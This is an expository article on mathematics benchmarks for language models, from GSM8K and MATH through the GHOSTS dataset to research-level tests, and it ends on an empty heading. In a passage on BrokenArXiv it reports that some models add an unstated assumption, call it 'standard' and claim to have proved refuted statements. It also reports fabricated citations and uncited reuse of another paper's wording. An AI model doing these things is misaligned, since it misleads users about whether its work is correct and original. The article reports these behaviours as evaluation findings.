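# Graduate-level mathematics benchmarks and the usefulness of language models to research mathematicians

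## What a mathematics benchmark measures

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of mathematical tasks with a grading rule, and researchers use it to score language models. The best-known early benchmarks contained school and contest problems. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced GHOSTS, the first collection in ordinary mathematical prose that working mathematicians built to cover graduate-level work. Later benchmarks extend to research questions and problems that nobody had solved. Model developers publish the scores, and a mathematician deciding whether a model is worth trying may have little other evidence.

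### From prompt to score

A language model is a program that continues text. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the process. The program splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Dozens of layers of arithmetic then mix these lists, so that the numbers at each position depend on the rest of the text. From the numbers at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. A geometry question goes through the same steps as a request for a recipe, and unless developers attach a calculator or a proof checker, nothing in the process tests whether a line of mathematics is true.

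The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts the next token well across a large body of web pages, books, papers and code. They then train it on written examples of instructions paired with good answers. After that, they have it generate its own answers and reward the better ones.

Since every new token depends on the ones before it, a model can also use the working it writes out as scratch paper. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school word problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer straight away. On harder contest problems, however, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks,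 Burns and colleagues, 2021) found that the models it tested did worse when they wrote out steps first.

A benchmark has four parts: a task, a response, a grader and a score. In MATH, a set of contest problems that Hendrycks and colleagues built, the task is the text of one problem, and the response is everything the model writes. The grader is a short program that compares the model's final answer, which must be inside a box command, with the stored answer. A few rules make equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. The score is the percentage of problems that pass. Other benchmarks use a mathematician as the grader, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, for example by labeling a proof valid or invalid.

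A benchmark score measures a model together with the method used to get answers from it. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical web pages and papers, on the MATH benchmark. The same model scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% when they took the most common final answer from 64 attempts. Code that calls a model many times in this way is called a harness. Minerva's harness only counted votes, but a more elaborate one might have the model draft a proof, check it and revise it.

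A score also omits most of what the responses contained. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only correct responses to problems that the strongest earlier models had all solved, so that scores could not distinguish the newer models. The text of the responses still helped to predict how those models would do on harder problems. When a model judge compared responses in pairs, the prediction error, averaged over four subject areas, was about a fifth of the error from using scores alone. The method was less reliable in mathematics, where it failed to beat the scores-only baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested.

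### The ladder of difficulty

School problems need arithmetic and careful reading. In a GSM8K example that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find how many she sells altogether. The answer is 72. Contest problems come from competitions for strong pupils. In one from MATH, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven: one all-yellow pair and six pairs of two different colours.

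Undergraduate problems, such as finding every function *y* whose second derivative equals −*y*, require applying a method from a standard course. *UGMathBench* (2025) covers 111 topics across differential equations, calculus, probability and other subjects.

A graduate-level problem is an exercise with a known solution, of the kind found in a master's or first-year doctoral course. GHOSTS includes this one from Walter Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis*: if *A* and *B* are compact subsets of a topological vector space, prove that *A* + *B* is compact. A topological vector space is a space where one can add points, scale them and take limits. Compact sets generalize the closed, bounded sets of the plane, and *A* + *B* is the set of all sums of a point of *A* and a point of *B*.

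Research-level problems arose in a mathematician's own work, or resemble questions that did, and need specialist knowledge. The 25 problems of *Riemann-Bench* (2026) came from professors, graduate students and olympiad medalists with doctorates, who had encountered them in their research. The top level consists of open problems, which had no known solution when the model received them and may not have one at all. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms.

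The labels "undergraduate" and "graduate" are rough. *MathSight* (2025) sorts problems by course and lists functional analysis as a graduate subject. But *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 245 proof problems, includes a functional analysis question about shifting infinite sequences in its undergraduate part.

The ladder is also misleading because it suggests a single scale, on which anyone who can do contest problems is halfway to graduate mathematics. A contest problem uses short definitions and depends on a trick that is hard to spot. The marble question is easy to understand, but it is harder to see that the all-yellow pair must be counted separately. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that contests also have a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past papers to train on. The International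 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, covers only algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

Most of the difficulty of a graduate problem lies in the definitions and the theory behind them. For example, if *A* and *B* are compact, the proof that *A* + *B* is compact takes one line. The pairs (*a*, *b*) form a compact set, addition is continuous, and a continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets. A student needs a course in topology to find this proof, but after that it is close to routine. Harder exercises chain many such facts together. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems that goes up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams and beyond, therefore focuses on the abstract properties of algebraic structures rather than on solving equations.

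Contest skill and advanced training do not always go together in people either. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of six university students one hour to solve 20 MATH problems without a calculator. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time IMO gold medalist got 18.

The evidence for models is similar but harder to interpret. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, with 35 points out of 42. Yet in July 2026 Kong and colleagues found that the best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 64.5% on undergraduate proofs and 48.9% on problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, far below what such models score on contests. Part of that gap exists because they had discarded problems that models solved reliably. The change in the models' ranking between the two levels is stronger evidence.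 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the open model Qwen3.5 on the undergraduate part, 46.5% to 40.0%, but lower on the doctoral part, 17.8% to 33.5%. The doctoral part has only 45 problems, so the second difference amounts to about seven of them.

### Answers and proofs

An answer is the object that the solver must find, such as a number or a formula. A proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true, and it fails if any necessary step fails. The marble problem has the answer 7, while the compactness problem gives a true statement and the whole task is to prove it.

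Final-answer grading marks only the number or formula at the end of a response. It takes little effort and is consistent, but a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns full marks. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for such cases in a mid-sized Minerva model's working on 100 random MATH questions. They estimated that 8% of the responses with the right final answer rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest of the five difficulty levels the figure was 30%, though it comes from at most 20 answers. Benchmark makers have since turned to large or intricate answers that are hard to guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) considers this only a partial defence, because the grader still doesn't check the reasoning.

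The grading method also affects which mathematics a benchmark includes. Lewkowycz and colleagues wanted solutions that a program could check, so when they collected 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems from MIT courses, they left out problems that required a proof. Kong and colleagues instead removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions.

In proof grading, a grader judges whether the whole written argument is correct and complete. The grader may be an expert, a language model or a proof checker such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. For example, given a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program either accepts it or reports an error.

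### GSM8K and MATH before 2023

Before GHOSTS, researchers mostly tested language models on GSM8K and MATH, using computers to grade the final answers. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had contractors write 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and compared different workers' answers to catch faulty problems. They thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests.

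The first models tested on MATH, in 2021, scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. Minerva reached about 50% the following year with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, better training data and majority voting. Frieder and colleagues cite that score when they describe the field before GHOSTS. For GSM8K, they cite the 58% that PaLM, the general model from which Google made Minerva, scored with the help of a calculator. Minerva had already reached 78.5% on GSM8K with majority voting.

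Public test problems can end up in training data, which is called contamination. A model whose training data included the marble problem and its solution can answer 7 without counting anything. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched Minerva's training pages for 100 problems that it had answered consistently across attempts, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and Minerva was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Later models' results on MATH are less clearly free of contamination. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists contamination as a known issue for MATH-500, a commonly used 500-problem sample of MATH.

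Their main subject is saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. They measure it by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the estimated sampling error of that gap. From this ratio, *R*, they compute an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With an estimated error of 3.4 points, *R* is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The error estimate is large because the formula treats 500 problems as if they were about 22 (the square root of 500), to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. Even with all 500 counted, the usual 95% margin would be about 1.4 points, still wider than the gap.

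*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MATH-500 scores.

Saturation can be good news because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, near-perfect scores on a valid test mean that models can do the task. Mathematicians may still doubt that the task resembles their research. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance in the real activity the test stands for. A driving test has it if people who do well on it go on to have fewer accidents. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) accepted that GSM8K and MATH indicate something about reasoning ability but judged them "largely irrelevant to mathematical practice". Mathematicians search the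 literature, form intermediate conjectures, hunt for counterexamples and look for analogies with other theorems, but neither benchmark contains such tasks.

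## GHOSTS: how the first graduate-level dataset was built and what it found

In January 2023 Simon Frieder, a computer scientist at Oxford, and seven colleagues began to test ChatGPT on tasks closer to a mathematician's daily work than those in GSM8K and MATH. OpenAI had released ChatGPT weeks earlier, and most of what people knew about its mathematical ability came from anecdotes on social media. According to Oxford's Department of Computer Science, existing tests mostly marked responses right or wrong, which was enough for common-sense reasoning but too coarse for advanced mathematics. The team wrote or collected 709 prompts, entered them on ChatGPT's website and graded every response by hand.

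### Six collections in one dataset

The letters of GHOSTS stand for six collections.

| Collection | Prompts | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Textbooks by Walter Rudin (functional analysis), James Munkres (topology) and Rick Durrett (probability) | Prove a statement or solve an exercise |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | The website Math StackExchange, two textbooks and MATH | Restore the missing part of a proof or solution |
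| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies*, a training book for contests | Solve a contest problem |
| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Test set of an earlier model trained to integrate | Find an integral |
| MATH | 138 | The MATH benchmark | Solve a school contest problem |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | Written by an expert on the team | Recall definitions, names and proof outlines |

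Only part of this is graduate mathematics. Grad-Text has 43 exercises from Rudin, 66 from Munkres and 21 from Durrett, all from the opening chapters, and even these vary in level. Munkres begins with sets and logic, and GPT-4's response in the released *GHOSTS* files shows that one of his exercises is to give the contrapositive and the converse of "if *x* < 0, then *x*² − *x* > 0". In Holes-in-Proofs, 102 of the 162 prompts come from the prealgebra and precalculus parts of MATH.

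The other 60 gaps are in more advanced proofs. For example, the team cut the equation that the mean value theorem provides from one argument about derivatives, and ChatGPT restored it correctly. Search-Engine-Aspects tests a model as a reference work. In 30 prompts, the model must define a named object, and in another 30 it must name an object from its description (such as "Banach space" for a complete normed space). The last 18 prompts require proof outlines of named theorems in functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of functions.

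The six collections are divided into 17 files. Each file is tagged by difficulty and question type, and five are also tagged by likely novelty. The four difficulty levels are elementary arithmetic (M1), symbolic problems such as integrals (M2), undergraduate and graduate exercises (M3) and olympiad problems (M4). Olympiad problems therefore rank above graduate exercises, the reverse of the usual order. Of the 709 prompts, 268 are at level M3, not counting the school contest problems from MATH, some of which are also tagged M3. The question types are stating a fact (Q1), giving an overview (Q2), computing (Q3), proving a theorem or solving a puzzle (Q4) and completing a proof (Q5).

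Each novelty tag marks a reason to think that a model had not simply seen the prompt and its solution in training. D1 marks the integrals, which the team converted to ordinary notation from the Polish notation of their source, where each operator comes before its arguments, so that 2 + *x* is written + 2 *x*. D2 marks the olympiad problems, because Engel's printed solutions are so short that repeating one would not show much understanding. D3 marks the Search-Engine-Aspects questions, which sound more like fragments of an oral exam than a textbook.

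### Ratings and codes

Every prompt got a new chat and a single response, with no follow-up questions. One of the authors then rated the response from 1 to 5. The grading instructions illustrate the scale with questions about prime divisors. A response about some other subject gets 1. If the question asks for the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37, the response "8 and 6" gets 2 (the model understood the question but the answer is entirely wrong) and "3 and 6" gets 3 (partially correct). If it asks for the prime divisors of 222, which are 2, 3 and 37, "3 and 37" gets 4 (mostly correct). Only a completely correct answer gets 5.

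The grader also marked particular faults with error codes, which begin with "e", and warning codes, which begin with "w". Warnings cover things that may annoy or mislead a reader even when the mathematics is right.

| Code | Fault |
|---|---|
| e1 | Missing information, or a part of the question ignored |
| e2 | A few wrong or vague statements |
| e3 | Many wrong or very vague statements |
| e4 | A wrong computation |
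| e5_1 | A plan to prove things unrelated to the claim |
| e5_2 | A missing proof step |
| e5_3 | A forgotten edge case |
| e5_4 | A step that does not follow from what came before |
| e5_5 | A circular argument |
| e6 | A broken rule or a misread term, such as adding odd numbers in a puzzle that allows only even ones |
| w1 | Essential related information left out, such as the name of a famous integral |
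| w2 | Rambling |
| w3 | Unrelated information |
| w4 | Odd behaviour, such as a strange proof structure or tone |
| w5 | Notation changed without reason |

Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 require at least one error code, and a 5 should have none. A response can have warning codes at any rating. Graders had to choose a subtype for e5, which covers faulty logic. They also noted how confident each response sounded and its branch of mathematics. They used 78 codes from the standard subject classification across the dataset, though real functions and functional analysis came up far more often than most other fields.

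### One response, graded

Frieder and colleagues print one complete entry to show the format. It uses an exercise from Rudin that asks for a proof that *A* + *B* is compact whenever *A* and *B* are. The statement is true because addition is continuous and *A* + *B* is the image of the compact set *A* × *B* under it.

The 30 January version of ChatGPT answered that the statement is false in general and offered a counterexample in the plane. It took *A* to be the horizontal segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and *B* the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). ChatGPT correctly identified their sum as the filled square of points whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1, but then said that the square is not compact. The square is compact because it is a closed and bounded subset of the plane.

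The grader gave the response a 2, with codes e3, e5_2 and e5_4, and commented only that the sum actually is compact. Under the definitions, ChatGPT avoided a 1 because it responded to the right question, but its conclusion deserves no partial credit because it denied a true statement. Code e5_4 fits the jump from "the sum is this square" to "the sum is not compact", and e5_2 fits the absence of any argument for that claim. Code e4 doesn't apply because ChatGPT computed the sum correctly. Code e3 is more debatable. The response makes two false statements, that the theorem fails and that the square is not compact, and another grader might have called that "a few" and used e2.

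The codes show that this response failed at a single inference about a standard object. This is more useful to a mathematician than a right-or-wrong mark, because it shows that the last line of a plausible counterexample needs checking.

### Results in 2023

Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at an average rating of 3.5. They describe it as the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings, which would be 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They get 3.5, or (2 + 5)/2, by treating 2 as the lowest rating, since a 1 means that the response missed the question. A model at the pass mark averages halfway between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", which is generous for proofs because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

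The 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20 and the 30 January version 3.29. Both failed on most files. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, averaged 4.15 on miniGHOSTS, a selection of 170 prompts, 10 from each of the 17 files. It passed every file except the second chapter of Rudin and the olympiad problems.

ChatGPT did best when a prompt described an object and asked for its name. The 9 January version averaged 4.30 on these prompts, its best result on any file, and correctly named Banach spaces, reflexive spaces and compact operators. It did worse when a word had several meanings. For example, when asked about distributions in functional analysis, where they generalize functions, it tended to answer about probability distributions. It could identify almost all the named theorems but made mistakes when stating them. When it listed the results needed to prove a theorem, it sometimes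 included consequences of the theorem itself.

On the textbook exercises, the 9 January version of ChatGPT did best on Munkres's sets and logic and much worse on everything else. One exercise was to find a function on the real line that is continuous at exactly one point. ChatGPT gave the function that equals *x*² everywhere except at 0, where it equals 1, and stated that it is continuous only at 0, when in fact it is continuous everywhere else. A correct answer is the function that equals *x* when *x* is rational and 0 when *x* is irrational. Yet the same version correctly proved that the integral of |*fg*| is at most the integral of |*g*| times the essential maximum of |*f*|, a standard inequality in measure theory.

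ChatGPT did worst on the olympiad problems. Three quarters of the 9 January version's responses got a 2, one got a 4 and none got a 5. It tried induction on many problems where the book's solutions used quite different ideas. Even the three responses the team picked as the best contain errors. One of these responses tries to prove that if each move swaps two neighbours in a row of numbers, an odd number of moves never restores the original order. The proof should use the fact that every swap switches the arrangement's parity between even and odd. ChatGPT wrote that a swap leaves the parity unchanged, then drew a conclusion that requires it to change.

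For 24 of the olympiad problems, the team also changed the prompt, either asking ChatGPT to go step by step or adding an explicit instruction such as "Prove that". With the 9 January version, wrong statements and computations became rarer but logical errors became more common, and the average rating rose only slightly.

On the integrals, the 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 2.51, with a 2 on 70% of the prompts. It integrated *x*²/2 to *x*³/3 instead of *x*³/6. It also said that the integral of 1/(2 + ln(3/2)) has no elementary formula, although the expression is a constant and its integral is that constant times *x*. Guillaume Lample and François Charton, who created the source data, had trained a model specifically for this task, and it solved nearly all of 500 test integrals. GPT-4 averaged 3.50 on its 10 integrals, exactly the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 1.43. One set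 of ratings with that average and spread is four 5s, one 4, one 3 and four 2s. With such ratings, a user would see the model solve some integrals perfectly and get others completely wrong, even though its average is a pass.

The MATH results are hard to compare with earlier ones. The 9 January version of ChatGPT got a 5 on 29% of its MATH problems and GPT-4 on 70% of a smaller set, while Minerva had scored about 50%. But Minerva's figure counts correct final answers after majority voting, whereas ChatGPT had one attempt and a correct final answer did not guarantee a 5. For example, in the released *GHOSTS* files, the 30 January version correctly gives 1 as the greatest common factor of 99 and 100 but gets a 4, with the comment that it could have explained a little more.

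Nearly all the responses, right or wrong, were worded confidently. The team gave ChatGPT two versions of one statement in different notation and asked whether they were equivalent. ChatGPT said yes without qualification, while Codex, an OpenAI model built for programming, said yes but expressed uncertainty. The team considered the confident tone especially deceptive for students, who are likely to use ChatGPT for textbook exercises like these. GPT-4 wrote longer answers, often with useful context, but received many more warnings for rambling and still made mistakes in simple calculations.

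Frieder and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was most useful as a search engine for mathematical facts, for people who could check its answers, and that GPT-4 could also handle undergraduate mathematics. The ratings support the first conclusion well, though it is based on a small set of questions that required recall and almost no reasoning.

### Same average, different answers

OpenAI promised improved mathematical capabilities in its release notes for the 30 January version. The average rating rose by 0.09, but the ratings of individual prompts changed much more. On miniGHOSTS, about the same number of responses got a 4 before and after the update, but fewer than half of them were to the same prompts.

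In the released *GHOSTS* file of object names, the average rating was 4.30 for the first version and 4.40 for the second. Seven of the 30 ratings changed, five up and two down. The first version wrongly called a function for which the preimage of every open set is open an "open function", and the second correctly called it continuous. But the first version correctly called nonnegative functions that add up to 1 a partition of unity, while the second called them a "probability simplex", which earned a 1.

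There are at least three possible causes. The update may have changed what the model could do. ChatGPT selects its words partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same prompt. The graders may also have judged similar responses differently. Each prompt had only one response and usually one grader, so the data cannot separate these effects. Whatever the cause, a mathematician who got a good answer one month had only weak evidence that ChatGPT would answer the same question well the next.

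### How reliable were the grades?

The project produced 1,636 ratings: 733 for each version of ChatGPT, including the 24 reworded olympiad prompts, and 170 for GPT-4. The graders were authors of the paper, with qualifications from a master's degree to a professorship, and the more senior ones took the harder prompts. Writing the prompts and grading the responses took several hundred hours. Human grading is the main strength of GHOSTS, since most of the responses were arguments that no program of the time could mark, but the work took too long for several people to grade everything.

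A second grader checked fewer than 10 randomly chosen responses from each dataset and sent doubtful ratings back to the original grader. The paper doesn't report how often two graders agreed. In the published version, Frieder and colleagues acknowledge that graders sometimes disagreed about ratings, and say they preferred a larger dataset to repeated grading. They also note that a proof has no single correct form to compare against, citing as an extreme case a collection of 122 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem.

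Some ratings in the released *GHOSTS* files are hard to defend even on school problems, where a correct answer was available. One problem asks which nonzero last digit *N* makes 21420*N* divisible by 6. The digit must be even and a multiple of 3, so it is 6. The 9 January version answered 3, which is odd, and got a 4. The 30 January version answered 6 with a valid argument and also got a 4, because the grader objected that it had assumed *N* was not zero, although the question states this.

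In another problem, a skater starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to the right. That is six and a quarter turns, so the skater ends up facing east. Both versions answered west, with one scoring 3 and the other 2.

In a more advanced case, GPT-4 correctly defined a Schauder basis, a sequence of elements such that every element of a space has a unique expansion as an infinite sum of their multiples. But it wrongly added that the powers 1, *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on form such a basis for the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. A sum of multiples of these powers that converges across the whole interval is a power series, so it is smooth everywhere between 0 and 1. The function |*x* − ½| is continuous but has a corner at ½, so it has no such expansion. The grader gave the response a 5 and included a warning only for rambling.

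Mistakes like these can partly cancel out over 709 prompts, but they matter more for individual files, which have 15 to 101 prompts in GHOSTS and only 10 in miniGHOSTS.

The grading instructions contain a small error. They illustrate codes e2 and e3 with the prime divisors of 30,030, which a footnote lists as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The product of those five numbers is only 2,310, because the list omits 13. The error spoils the example for e2, which treats the response "2, 3, 5, 7, 13" as containing a wrong statement. All five numbers are correct and the response only leaves out 11, so the proper code is e1, for missing information. No score depends on the footnote, but the error survived into the published version and shows that a benchmark's answer key also needs checking. The team also found a flaw in MATH, where a problem filed under counting and probability asks for the value of 101³ − 3·101²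 + 3·101 − 1, which is (101 − 1)³, or one million.

### Weak points in the design

The most serious doubt about the textbook exercises is contamination. None of the 130 Grad-Text prompts has a novelty tag. Solutions to exercises from standard course texts like Rudin, Munkres and Durrett are easy to find online, and the proofs from Math StackExchange were already public web pages. A correct response could therefore reproduce a solution from the training data. Failures are better evidence, because a model that gets a famous exercise wrong has not benefited much from having seen it. Most of the interesting results in 2023 were failures, so contamination affected the conclusions less than it would with a stronger model.

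Frieder and colleagues also wrote that anyone hoping to pass a graduate exam would do better to copy from an "average peer" than to use ChatGPT, and that the models were well below the level of a graduate student. No students attempted the 709 prompts, so this comparison rests on the judgement of people who know what graduate students can do. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested only six people on MATH, but that at least gave readers some human scores to compare. The GHOSTS comparison was probably right about ChatGPT, given responses like the one on compact sets, but it is harder to accept for GPT-4, which averaged 4.15 and passed four of the five textbook files.

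The claim that GPT-4 failed at graduate level depends on very few prompts. Its average rating was below the pass mark on only one textbook file, the second chapter of Rudin, where it was tested on 10 of the 15 exercises. If ratings varied as much as they did on the integrals, an average over 10 prompts has a margin of error of about one rating point in either direction, so a slightly different choice of exercises could have changed whether a file passed.

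GPT-4's average of 4.15 is also not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 3.29, because miniGHOSTS gives every file the same weight. The olympiad problems and the integrals, where ChatGPT did badly, make up 28% of GHOSTS but only 12% of miniGHOSTS. If the remaining prompts kept their average, the 9 January version would score roughly 3.4 on miniGHOSTS instead of 3.20, with no change in the model. When the team compared all three models on the same 170 prompts, GPT-4 still did better, with almost twice as many 5s as ChatGPT and about half as many 1s and 2s.

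The team built miniGHOSTS by looking for sets of 10 prompts from each file that reproduced the average and spread of the file's scores for the 30 January version of ChatGPT, then choosing among those sets by hand for variety. A set chosen to represent one model's performance may not represent another's. In the published version of the paper, Frieder and colleagues state that miniGHOSTS is for comparing other models with the 30 January ChatGPT, not for measuring their absolute ability. Their pass-or-fail verdicts on GPT-4 go beyond that purpose because they judge absolute ability.

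### What became of the dataset

The team first planned to keep adding prompts and testing new models, but by the published version they considered the dataset frozen apart from corrections. They also added microGHOSTS, a set of 14 difficult questions with full solutions, so that developers without mathematical training could do a quick first check of a model.

Copyright limits what others can do with the rest. The team withheld the text of the exercises from Rudin, Munkres, Durrett and Engel, and gave page references instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GHOSTS* page, which makes the individual ratings available for reuse, has 478 items with released prompt text, the number left after removing the 130 textbook exercises and the 101 olympiad problems. The easily reusable part therefore lacks the exercises that were the basis for calling GHOSTS graduate-level. The page lists the dataset as not saturated,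 but its ratings are for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this describes the models of 2023.

Some of the exercises were out of date within the year. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023) reprinted the exercise about a function continuous at one point and noted that GPT-4 could now answer it. By 2026, short textbook exercises were a poor way to find the limits of the best models. Kong and colleagues discarded problems that models solved reliably when choosing their proof problems that year, which would probably have ruled out Rudin's exercise on compact sets.

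## What research mathematicians need from a model

Research mathematicians start without what a textbook exercise provides: a statement to prove, a guarantee that it is true and, usually, a preceding chapter that contains the tools. For example, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematician Marc Lackenby used a Google DeepMind harness, which runs several Gemini-based agents in parallel, on an open problem about finite groups. These are finite collections of operations that one can combine and undo.

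A presentation describes a group by generators and relations between them. For example, the generator *a* and the relation *a*² = 1 give the group with two elements, 1 and *a*. This presentation is "just finite", which means that removing any relation makes the group infinite. Without *a*² = 1, the powers *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on are all different. Adding the relation *a*⁴ = 1 gives another presentation of the same group, but this one is not "just finite", because removing *a*⁴ = 1 leaves the group unchanged. The open problem was whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation.

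The harness ran a computer search, found two presentations that are not "just finite" and worked out a general way to construct more. It noted that these did not settle the question, since the same groups might have other presentations that are. A reviewing agent then found a way to prove that the answer is yes. A reviewing agent flagged a gap in the written proof, and Lackenby saw how to fill it. He then generalized the result, added examples and ran a final review, which found two minor issues.

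### A chain of tasks

The table divides research into nine tasks. Real projects go back and forth between them, as Lackenby's did.

| Task | What good help would be | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Questions that specialists want answered and have some chance of answering | Ratings of how interesting a problem is |
| Finding definitions | A concept that makes several results easier to state or prove | No established test |
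| Searching the literature | The exact theorem needed, even if it appears under another name | Searches with a known target |
| Testing examples | Small cases, and a counterexample before anyone spends a month on a proof | Counterexamples that a computer can verify |
| Conjecturing lemmas | An intermediate statement that is new, probably true and strong enough to be useful | Comparisons by model judges |
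| Proving | A complete argument, or a clear account of where the attempt got stuck | Most existing benchmarks |
| Checking | The errors that matter, with few false alarms | Papers with real errors, and false statements |
| Writing | A text that shows the main idea and the hard steps | Expert referees, and automatic measures of style |
| Citing | Credit for earlier ideas, and references that contain the claimed result | Expert referees, and citation checkers |

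The tests are weakest at the early stages of research, where mathematicians form conjectures and definitions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consider good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but they tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for testing the rest. A definition is particularly hard to grade because its value depends on what other people later do with it.

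Researchers have begun to study how models judge questions, because agents now produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them and someone has to choose among them. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares people's and models' ratings of how interesting a problem is, and their reasons. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) examines whether a model can learn to predict how interesting a theorem is before anyone has used it. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), model judges compare two conjectures inspired by the same paper, after separate checks for serious objections, such as that the result is already known. The judges see each pair in both orders, in case the order affects their choice. These methods measure opinions about a conjecture, but a mathematician needs to know whether working on it will be fruitful.

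Literature search is easier to test because the right theorem is known in advance. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes a search engine that matches a query to short plain-language summaries of theorems. On queries from professional mathematicians, the right theorem was among its first 20 results 45.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. So a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a result is new. Papers are sometimes withdrawn because earlier work already contained their results. This was the reason for 2.5% of the withdrawals in a study of over 14,000 withdrawn preprints.

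*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates counterexample tasks by removing a hypothesis from a known theorem. For example, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is bounded, but this is false if the interval doesn't have to be closed, because 1/*x* is continuous for *x* between 0 and 1 but grows without limit near 0. The model has to find a counterexample and prove in Lean that it works. Li and colleagues think AI research has neglected counterexamples in favour of proofs, although a mathematician facing a new conjecture needs both.

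Even realistic proof benchmarks leave out the work of finding the right lemma and deciding what it should assume. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas from new preprints and adds the definitions and assumptions needed to understand them. This is a fair test of proving, but the model starts with a lemma that someone else has already chosen and stated.

In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues knew of no benchmark for finding mistakes in research-level mathematics. That November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduced MathErrataBench, which measures how well models find issues in research papers. Its developers were wary of planting errors in correct papers, because such errors can be unnatural. They also found that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos. If a model reports both in the same tone, the reader still has to work out which ones matter.

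Models would also save mathematicians checking time if they reported when a proof had failed. In BrokenArXiv, a benchmark described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), models try to prove statements that new papers have refuted. A good response rejects the statement or reports that the attempt failed. Some models instead add an assumption, call it "standard" and claim success. Kong and colleagues found that models' strengths in proving and checking did not match, so skill at proving doesn't guarantee skill at checking.

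Tests of writing are narrower. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduces ProofRank, which uses competition problems to measure qualities such as how concise a proof is, how much tedious calculation it needs and how accessible its techniques are. Proof quality differed substantially between models, and correctness scores mostly didn't reflect those differences. Referees for Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the models' research proofs often gave routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

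Citations were also poor. According to *QED* (2026), a high percentage of the citations that strong models gave in research-level proofs contained errors when no separate program checked them. Some cited theorems did not exist, and some sources did not contain the claimed statement. Several AI solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues collected reused phrases, terminology and even labels from a paper by the problem's contributor without citing it, which the editors would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission. Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), human authors remain responsible for complete and accurate citations, so when a model omits citations, its user has to find them and is responsible for any still missing.

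### Four uses recommended in 2023

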